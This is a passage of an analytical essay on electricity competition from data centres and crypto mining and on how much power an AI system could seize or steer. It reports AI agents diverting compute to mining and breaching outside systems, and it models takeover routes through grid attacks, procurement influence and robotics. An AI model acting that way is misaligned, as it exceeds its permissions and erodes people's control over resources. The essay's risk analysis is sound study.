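The Mayor of London reported in February 2025 that the authority had helped unlock stalled sites with at least 11,690 homes, nearly all those it knew about. But the short-term measures don't replace the transmission upgrade, and demand is still growing. The London Assembly's *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025) cites forecasts that data center demand in London will grow by 200 to 600%. The assembly wants the British government to create a separate planning category for data centers, so that planners can consider their electricity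 use before approving them.

### Bitcoin mining in upstate New York

Cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent for a buyer that always wants more electricity. Miners run specialized computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles, and the miner who solves one first receives new coins. A mine needs few staff and can operate wherever power is cheap. As long as the coins are worth more than they cost to mine, miners can make more money by adding machines.

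In Plattsburgh, a city in northern New York, two cryptocurrency mining companies used so much of the cheap hydropower that the city had to buy more power at higher rates during a cold spell. Monthly household bills rose by nearly $10 in January 2018. The mayor proposed a halt to new mining that month, and in March the city council unanimously approved an 18-month ban.

Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2023), in *When cryptomining comes to town*, estimated the cost across upstate New York, excluding New York City and Long Island. They had to separate the effect of mining from other influences on electricity prices. A cold month, for example, raises both the price and the amount people use, so a simple comparison could make it look as if people buy more when power costs more.

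Their solution was to use the price of Bitcoin as an instrument, something that shifts electricity prices without otherwise affecting how much people use. When Bitcoin rises, mining becomes more profitable and miners use more power. This raises the price for everyone on the grid, but it gives a family no other reason to change its heating or lighting. The method has two stages:

1. estimate how much local wholesale electricity prices rise when the price of Bitcoin rises;
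2. use only that part of the price change to estimate how households and small businesses respond.

The second stage fits the equation

log(use) = a + cX − b × log(price),

where *X* stands for other influences on demand, *a* and *c* are constants, and *b* measures how strongly customers respond to price. For households *b* is 0.07, so a 10% price increase reduces their use by about 0.7%. For small businesses it is 0.17. Both groups mostly keep using electricity and pay more.

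Benetton and colleagues then compared prices with and without mining. The loss to customers is the area under their demand curve between the two prices:

loss = ∫ use(p) dp, from the price without mining to the price with it.

Suppose a household uses 1,000 kWh at 10 cents per kWh and mining raises the price to 11 cents. The household cuts its use to about 993 kWh and pays $9.27 more. Its full loss is $9.97, because it also gives up about 7 kWh that were worth more to it than they had cost.

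On this basis, mining cost households $204 million a year and small businesses $92 million, or $88 a year for the average household and $168 for the average small business. The household figure is consistent with the nearly $10 a month in Plattsburgh, where the effect was concentrated in one cold winter. An earlier version of the paper, Benetton, Compiani and Morse (2022), put the totals at $189 million and $90 million, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the changes between versions.

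Towns with mines collected almost $40 million in additional tax revenue, about 14% of the losses. Benetton and colleagues found mines in only 15 communities, but the grid's pricing system can spread the cost well beyond them. A town that accepts a mine therefore collects the taxes while its neighbors share the higher prices, so it has less reason to refuse.

The estimate assumes that the price of Bitcoin affects electricity prices only through mining. That may not hold, because Bitcoin was near its record price in the unusually cold winter of 2017–18, when electricity would have become more expensive anyway. When Benetton and colleagues removed the effects of weather first, the cost estimates barely changed. They also found the mines by searching local news, so they may have missed some.

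When electricity prices are high, miners cut their use more than households do. Benetton and colleagues quote an executive whose mining company owned a power plant and would sell the electricity or mine with it, depending on which paid more at the time. AI data centers will probably cut back less than miners, because renting out an AI chip brings in several times what its electricity usually costs.

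### Shortages in Kazakhstan and inland China

China had hosted most of the world's cryptocurrency mining until it banned the practice in 2021. Many miners then moved to Kazakhstan, where electricity was cheap. On September 30, the website of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan (2021) reported that electricity use had grown 7% in a year. Officials blamed mining, and the grid operator KEGOC confirmed that a shortage had begun. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* reports 8% growth for all of 2021, compared with the usual 1 to 2% a year, and describes months of local outages.

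In a statement reported by Forkast, KEGOC attributed the shortage to more than 1,000 MW of mining demand and to more frequent emergencies at power plants. Breakdowns at three plants had removed over 1,000 MW of supply, about as much as mining had added to demand. The government didn't know exactly how much mining there was. According to Fortune (2021), it estimated that illegal mines might be using up to twice as much electricity as registered ones.

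Officials moved quickly against the mines they knew about. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reports that the energy ministry dropped a plan to restrict new miners after a public discussion in October, but changed the law to let KEGOC limit miners' power in a shortage. Didar Bekbauov's company Xive, which hosted mining machines, had no power about half the time at first, then 80% of the time and, after a few weeks, all the time. Bekbauov complained that officials were making mining a scapegoat.

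Less than four months after the government confirmed the shortage, KEGOC canceled all planned supply to miners from January 24 to 31, 2022, according to a memo cited in CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). On January 25, southern Kazakhstan lost power for about 12 hours, along with Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan. The blackout came a day after the cutoff began, so demand from registered miners probably wasn't the immediate cause, though illegal mines may still have been running. After that month's unrest and blackouts, the government restricted miners' access to the grid and the industry gradually left, according to bne IntelliNews' *How cryptocurrency mining froze a Kazakh city*.

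Provinces in inland China fix electricity prices and seldom change them, so local authorities may have to ration power when cryptocurrency mines push demand above supply. Benetton and colleagues compared 52 inland cities that had mines with others that didn't. After mining arrived, investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19% a year, wages by 10% and local economic output by 8.2%. The researchers think mining crowded out businesses that would have hired and invested more.

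The Chinese results are less certain than those from New York. Miners chose cities with cheap power and friendly governments, and the economies of those cities might have developed differently anyway. The statistical method adjusts for some of these differences, but others may remain. Local statistics may also have left out what the mines produced, which could explain part of the measured fall in output.

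### The dispute over Lake Tahoe

In 2026, news reports said that data centers were taking electricity from residents around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border. Liberty Utilities, which supplies the California side, had bought about 75% of its power from the Nevada utility NV Energy. In March, Liberty told California's regulator that this arrangement would end and it needed a new supplier.

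The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution E-5458* (2026) reports that Liberty has about 49,000 customers and a peak demand of 141 MW, comparable to one large data center. The commission states that new demand in northern Nevada, including from data centers, led NV Energy to end its agreement with Liberty. But the commission cites Liberty's own filing, and Liberty had a reason to present the change as unforeseeable.

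NV Energy denies that data centers influenced its decision to stop supplying Liberty. A spokesperson said in T&D World's *Are Lake Tahoe Residents Really Losing Electricity Supply to Data Center Hyperscalers?* that the separation follows from a 2009 agreement. A group representing small businesses told the commission that NV Energy had already announced in a 2024 filing that it would end the service. The commission agreed that NV Energy had never meant to supply Liberty's customers indefinitely and that Liberty should have planned earlier.

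Both explanations can be partly true. NV Energy had repeatedly extended the temporary arrangement, and Liberty believes NV Energy would have extended it again without the data center boom. Carollo reports in *Nevada utility to Lake Tahoe* that an NV Energy director said data centers had driven requests that would triple the company's peak capacity. A utility with that many new customers has less reason to keep extending a contract it was free to end.

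No household is due to lose power. NV Energy will keep supplying Liberty until a new transmission line opens or until December 2027, whichever is later, and Liberty can use NV Energy's lines until 2048. The commission approved the search for a supplier in July, about four months after Liberty applied. It also required Liberty to consider contracts as short as 18 months, after the state's consumer advocate warned that a five-year minimum could lock in high prices. *Competitive bidding window for new Liberty energy supplier has closed* (Peterson, 2026) reports that bidding closed with strong interest from suppliers, and Liberty expects to report the results in early 2027. So far, the evidence shows only that a community had to replace its supplier. If the new contract costs much more because data centers want the same power, Tahoe will be a case of crowding out through price.

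### Whether price and queues come first

The cases only partly fit a pattern that seems plausible, in which people face higher prices and longer queues before they lose physical supply, and governments then restrict the new load.

| Place | What others lost | Form | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | No fall in electricity use | None visible in the consumption figures | Near-halt on new connections from 2021, then conditions from December 2025 |
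| West London | Time, as new homes waited for connections | Queue | First remedy after about a year, with no cut to data centers |
| Upstate New York | About $296 million a year | Price | Plattsburgh paused new mining within about two months of the high bills |
| Kazakhstan | Reliable supply, during local outages | Physical shortage | Full cutoff of known miners in under four months |
| Inland China | Power for other businesses | Physical shortage | National mining ban in 2021 |
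| Lake Tahoe | A long-standing supplier | Possibly price | Approval to seek a new supplier after four months |

In New York, wholesale prices could rise, so people paid more but kept their supply. In west London, the network companies controlled who could connect, so the shortage delayed new connections. Inland China had fixed prices, and many of Kazakhstan's miners drew power illegally. Neither prices nor a connection queue held back demand in these places, so the shortage directly affected other customers' supply. A better rule is that people lose supply last where prices can rise and utilities control connections.

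Authorities didn't always restrict data centers when electricity was scarce. In west London, they found room for housing without reducing the data centers' capacity. Benetton and colleagues describe a Norwegian case in which the ammunition maker Nammo complained in 2023 that it couldn't expand because a TikTok data center used so much of the local electricity. The utility replied that it served customers in the order they applied. The data center had applied first, and nobody intervened on Nammo's behalf.

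These cases also drew attention because something had gone wrong. The table leaves out places where a data center arrived and nobody noticed a difference, so it can't show how often computing crowds people out.

### Why AI may be harder to restrict than mining

Cryptocurrency miners had few defenders. Kazakhstan's president said the country saw practically no financial return from them, and in New York they created few jobs. In Kazakhstan, even mines run by relatives of powerful people lost their grid connection, bne IntelliNews reports. Cutting off a mine also harms almost nobody except its owner, because the cryptocurrency's network keeps running on other computers.

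AI data centers have more support than the miners had. Governments compete for the investment, and Britain has classed data centers as critical national infrastructure. Hospitals, banks and other businesses may depend on a site's computers, so switching off the site could harm many people far away. AI companies would also lose much of what they spent on a site if they moved the equipment, so they have a strong reason to fight restrictions rather than leave as the miners did.

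Governments can restrict data centers even when they support them. Ireland's government wanted data centers and still required new ones to provide their own electricity generation, and the governor of Texas has called for a halt to new connections. Large data centers are also much easier to find than illegal cryptocurrency mines, and higher household bills give politicians a reason to act.

But AI companies could weaken restrictions without defeating them, by winning a delay or an exemption for sites that already have a grid connection. An exemption like that let Ireland's data centers keep growing after 2021.

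## How much electricity an AI system could itself control

In all of these local cases, mine owners and data center companies, not AI systems, chose the sites, applied for connections and paid the bills. An AI system seeking electricity for itself could use processors that others had installed, interfere with grid equipment, or influence the people who buy power and make the rules. These routes can be compared by how many megawatts the system would control and for how many hours, since controlling a lot of power for an hour can yield less energy than controlling a little for a year.

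### From processors to megawatts

Charles River Associates assumes 1,417 watts per AI chip, including its share of the power used by the server and the building. At that rate, 1,000 chips running at full power draw about 1.4 MW.

| Processors | Power at full use | Energy in a day | Texas homes with the same demand at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 34 MWh | about 350 |
| 100,000 | 142 MW | 3,400 MWh | about 35,000 |
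| 1 million | 1,417 MW | 34,000 MWh | about 350,000 |

Raising PJM's record demand of about 168,000 MW by 1% would take nearly 1.2 million additional processors.

If an AI system took over processors that were already running, it would change who benefits from their work but add little to electricity demand. Suppose 1,000 processors run at an average of 70% of full power and together draw about 1 MW. If the system diverted all of them to its own purposes and ran them at full power, their demand would rise by about 0.4 MW. If they were already at full power, their demand wouldn't rise.

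A site's equipment and connection agreement also cap its demand. A data center built for 100 MW and drawing 70 MW can add at most 30 MW, because its transformers, cables and cooling can't support more. The owner would have reason to notice even that increase, which would cost about $82,000 a day at PJM's average wholesale cost in the first half of 2026.

The owner would lose much more in computing than in electricity, because a chip that rents for $2 an hour uses only about 16 cents of power in that time. To use more electricity than the site already did, an AI system would need more chips and a larger power connection, which somebody would have to build.

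At least one AI agent has already taken computing resources without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an AI agent in training on Alibaba's cloud, diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining without being asked. This is close to the resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted, but the researchers call it a side effect of training, and they don't give the number of processors. The mining took computing away from training, so the same machines would have used much of the electricity anyway.

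Agents have also entered computer systems outside their developers' control. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in 2026 in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. These incidents are evidence that agents can exceed their permissions, but controlling a power supply would take much more than access to a computer.

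### What attacks on power grids have achieved

Most public evidence about interference with grid equipment comes from human attackers. In December 2015, attackers cut power to up to 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies for several hours, according to E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). E-ISAC, which shares security information among North American power companies, rated the national effect as low because the outage was short and reached few of the country's customers. If each customer drew an illustrative 1 kilowatt, the attackers cut off up to about 225 MW.

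A second attack hit Kyiv just before midnight on December 17, 2016. The national power company, Ukrenergo, reported that 144.9 MW of demand served by the city's utility and 58 MW served by the regional one lost supply, according to the news agency UNIAN. The total of about 203 MW was roughly a fifth of Kyiv's consumption at that hour. Ukrenergo's head said staff switched the equipment to manual operation, began restoring power after 30 minutes and finished within an hour and a quarter, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016). The energy that customers lost was therefore at most

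203 MW × 1.25 hours = 254 MWh,

which a 1 GW data center uses in about 15 minutes.

The attack on Poland on December 29, 2025, reached more equipment but affected customers less. CERT Polska, the national team that handles computer security incidents, says in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that more than 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the local grid operators but kept generating. ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* (2026) puts the sites' combined capacity at about 1.2 GW, or roughly 5% of national output. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all the farms had stopped.

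The attackers also failed to interrupt heating from a large plant that supplies almost half a million customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed in August that they had also shut down a steam turbine at a smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. Operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and residents kept their heat. Still, the shutdown shows that the Polish government (2026) gave too favorable an account in January, when it said there had been "no blackout or other negative consequences".

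These attacks affected less power than some accidents. In July 2026, badly tightened bolts on a Virginia power line led to a loss of demand almost 19 times as large as the Kyiv cut. Physical destruction has done far more lasting damage. On one winter day during Russia's bombardment of the Ukrainian grid, most regions had scheduled hourly outages for all types of consumer, with additional limits on industry, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy.

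A more capable attacker might do more damage than the three known campaigns did. In Poland, the attackers disabled some equipment beyond repair, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, and a utility can't fix broken equipment by switching to manual control. If an attack destroyed a large transformer, replacing it could take two to three years. But an attack that destroyed the grid would also cut off the electricity that an AI system's own computers needed.

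### Why a blackout gives a data center no extra power

When households stop using electricity, power plants generate less, and the unused power does not go to a nearby data center. Suppose a data center draws 100 MW, the most its connection allows, and an attacker cuts off homes that were using 200 MW. The grid now has 200 MW too much, so generators reduce their output, and the data center still draws 100 MW.

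Electricity that other customers lose could help the data center only during a shortage in which the grid operator would otherwise have cut the data center's own power. Many large data centers are already excluded from rotating neighborhood outages, so they would gain little. A grid disturbance can also make a data center's equipment switch to backup power, as happened in Virginia, and a general blackout would cut off the data center too.

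Manual operation limits how long an attacker can keep people disconnected. Once a crew is working the switches at a substation, remote access gives the attacker little control over them. After the 2016 attack, Ukrenergo moved all its automated facilities to local control until the investigation ended, according to UNIAN. Manual operation works only if the utility has enough trained people who can reach its substations and the equipment still works.

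A utility can limit the data center's electricity use by opening a switch outside the site, and software running the computers can't override the switch if nothing connects the two. Backup generators would keep the site running until their fuel ran out. A 100 MW site with enough fuel for two days could use another 4,800 MWh, about 19 times the electricity customers lost in Kyiv. After that, it would depend on fuel deliveries, which people could stop.

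### Software and AI in grid operations

Conventional software already directs much of a grid's operation. About every five minutes, market programs calculate how much each power plant should produce. Control systems adjust some plants every few seconds, and relays disconnect faulty equipment before a person could react. Engineers set the rules for these programs, and dispatchers supervise them and can intervene.

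AI plays a smaller part so far. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools in use at the Texas grid operator, which manages about 1,250 generating units with more than 142.6 GW of combined capacity. One tool forecasts the charge left in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and the other detects unusual market prices. ERCOT sees potential for systems that give its operators real-time recommendations. It regards large language models as supporting tools that need expert supervision, partly because they lack safeguards and aren't adapted to the physics of power systems. But it wants more automation, including in real-time control.

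Other projects would bring AI closer to operating decisions. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). ERCOT is also working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for planning new connections (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). The Texas queue held about 474 GW of large loads in August 2026, so a tool that helps engineers study connections could influence far more electricity than any attacker has switched off, though it would not have the authority to approve a connection.

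Formal authority protects people only if they can check the advice they receive. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) describes utilities using AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to trace which information an AI system had used, how it had acted or why.

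Utility Dive quotes Marc Spieler of NVIDIA as saying that people will remain involved in decisions for now. NVIDIA sells AI chips, so it has an interest in reassuring utilities. The same article reports concern that algorithms could bypass human decisions and cause the failures they are supposed to prevent. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that an audit in New York cited risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI.

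A small error in a demand forecast can involve a lot of power. When ERCOT's demand reached 85.5 GW in August 2023, a forecast 2% too low would have missed 1,710 MW, more than eight times the Kyiv cut. Operators hold reserves for such errors and can see them on meters as demand develops. An AI system's forecasting error could make a shortage more likely, but it wouldn't deliver any electricity to the system.

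### Influence through owners, contracts and governments

An AI system that advised a company could affect far more electricity than an intruder, because the company can simply buy it. A contract for a constant 1 GW over ten years covers

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 10 years = 87.6 TWh,

or about 345,000 times the energy that customers lost in the 2016 Kyiv attack. The utility would deliver it willingly, and the law would protect the contract.

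*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of this kind of loss of control, argues that people could lose their influence over society without any sudden takeover or coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. Governments and economies currently serve people fairly well because people steer them directly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, institutions will have less need to keep people healthy, educated or satisfied.

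Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in one part of society to reinforce changes in others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit to influence laws and public opinion, and favorable laws then bring them more profit. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, rather than on citizens' work, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Eventually, people might lose so much control over resources that they couldn't get what they need to survive.

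The argument might apply to electricity as follows. A company uses an AI system to choose sites and negotiate for power because the system does this better than the staff. Managers begin to approve its recommendations with little review and sign contracts that bind the company for years. The company then uses AI to prepare its case for faster connections, exemptions from curtailment or critical status for its sites. The government grants these requests because it depends on data centers for revenue and defense. The AI system doesn't need to own or break into a power plant, and no single decision has to look dangerous.

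*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic needs. It classifies this risk as unintentional and arising from many AI systems rather than one. The sequence is based on a scenario of gradual disempowerment, so it helps organize the argument but adds little independent evidence that these events will happen.

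Money would limit an AI system that tried to expand from its own earnings. Suppose an AI-run business starts with 1,000 processors, earns $2 an hour from each, and spends everything left after paying for electricity on more capacity. Each processor clears about $16,100 a year. At the IEA's $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, capacity for another one costs about $57,000 to $71,000. The business therefore grows by 23 to 28% a year, and the time it needs to go from 1.4 MW to 1 GW is

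years = ln(1,000/1.417) / ln(1 + growth rate) = 26 to 32 years,

even if its chips never wear out. Higher earnings or cheaper chips would shorten this, but outside money would shorten it far more. Investors and lenders can pay for a gigawatt site at once, so they and the company's managers would have to trust the AI system with their money.

### Whether ownership keeps people in control

According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen assumes in his response to Kulveit and colleagues that people will own and therefore control every AI system, and that any threat would have to come from AI systems coordinating with one another. Mowshowitz, who strongly agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, rejects both assumptions. He expects many people to make their AI systems autonomous on purpose because constant supervision is slow and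 expensive. Owners who insist on checking everything would then lose business to those who don't.

Ownership protects electricity better than it protects most things an AI system might use. At a large site, a customer signs the contract, somebody has to pay the bill, and the utility can disconnect the power. An AI system might copy itself onto another computer, but it can't increase a site's power supply by copying itself. Mowshowitz's objection still applies, however, to an owner who has stopped making real decisions. If a company always approves what its AI system recommends, its right to refuse offers little protection until somebody uses it.

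Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. Mowshowitz doubts that such rules would work, because countries and companies compete, people could act as fronts for AI systems, and supervisors can't improve decisions they don't understand. Fronts would be less effective at hiding a large data center, because regulators could still find the building and limit its electricity, regardless of who signed the contract. Regulators would find it much harder to tell whether a person or an AI system had made a company's decisions.

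*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism. It examines the mechanisms in this scenario and in another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that gradual accounts share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Electricity is one reason to question that assumption, because higher bills can turn voters against data centers, and a shortage of turbines or grid connections can delay them for years. Ireland, for example, nearly stopped connecting new data centers to its grid while people still controlled its government.

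Such interruptions may not last, however. Ireland's existing data centers kept growing, and governments have economic and military reasons to support AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will find it harder to push back as they lose their jobs and political influence, so today's resistance is only weak evidence about a future in which AI does most of the work. But restrictions that come early enough could prevent that future, and a scenario that assumes uninterrupted progress can't show how likely this is.

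### Seizure compared with influence

| Route | Power affected | Duration | What an AI system would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting 1,000 busy processors | 1.4 MW, most of it already in use | Until the owner stops it | Computing, with little or no increase in electricity use |
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225 MW, at 1 kilowatt per customer | Several hours | No electricity |
| Kyiv, 2016 | 203 MW | Up to 1 hour 15 minutes | No electricity |
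| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | About 1,200 MW lost remote control but kept generating | No loss of supply | No electricity |
| A company's contract for 1 GW | 1,000 MW | Ten years, for example | Up to 1,000 MW, while the company lets it use the site |

An AI system could more plausibly gain enough electricity to affect a region through influence than through attack. An attacker has to overcome people who are trying to restore control, and even a successful attack can leave it with no electricity to use. A buyer has the help of utilities, lenders and construction firms because they expect to be paid. But many of them can refuse, and building a site takes years, which gives managers and regulators time to change course.

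But influence is also much harder to attribute to AI. Companies were seeking gigawatts of power before AI systems could run their procurement, and the profits from computing are enough to explain why. If an AI system recommends a contract that its owner wanted anyway, its advice hasn't displaced anyone. To attribute a purchase to the system, an investigator would need evidence that the company would otherwise have bought less, or that managers could no longer reject the system's advice in practice. Records of what the system read and recommended would help, but Wilden's expert said most utilities couldn't reconstruct such records for their own AI tools.

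The two routes could also reinforce each other. An agent that exceeds its permissions might mislead the managers who rely on it, and a company with political influence might resist an investigation. The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 make the first possibility more than theoretical, but none of them shows an agent using unauthorized access to obtain a power contract.

### If AI systems ran robots, factories and power plants

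Most of these limits depend on people doing physical work. Crews restore substations by hand, technicians install chips, and drivers deliver fuel. If robots controlled by an AI system did these jobs, people would be less able to stop the system by refusing to cooperate. A utility that had replaced its crews with robots might have nobody left who could operate the grid manually.

On-site power plants would weaken the utility's control, because opening a grid switch doesn't stop a data center that generates all its own electricity. If the data center burns gas, somebody can still close the pipeline. Solar panels and batteries would remove that option too, but they would need a lot of land. At Benson-Tilsen and Soares' estimate of about 2.8 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square meter a day, panels that convert a fifth of it to electricity would have to cover about 43 square kilometers to supply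 a constant 1 GW. People could easily see such a site, but they would still need a way to shut it down.

Automated factories would also weaken the limits set by construction time and money. Robots that built turbines, transformers, chips and more robots could speed up the supply of all four. Households would benefit if the new equipment served everyone, so automation alone wouldn't crowd people out. People would be at risk if AI systems controlled the factories and decided who received the equipment. Those systems would then have less reason to trade with people for what they needed.

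Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, whose personal estimate was that an irreversible loss of control through economic competition or psychological influence could be one to five years away, but human extinction 10 to 20 years away, partly because robotics is hard. If he is right about the order, people could still be running power plants and repair crews after losing control of the companies and governments that direct them.
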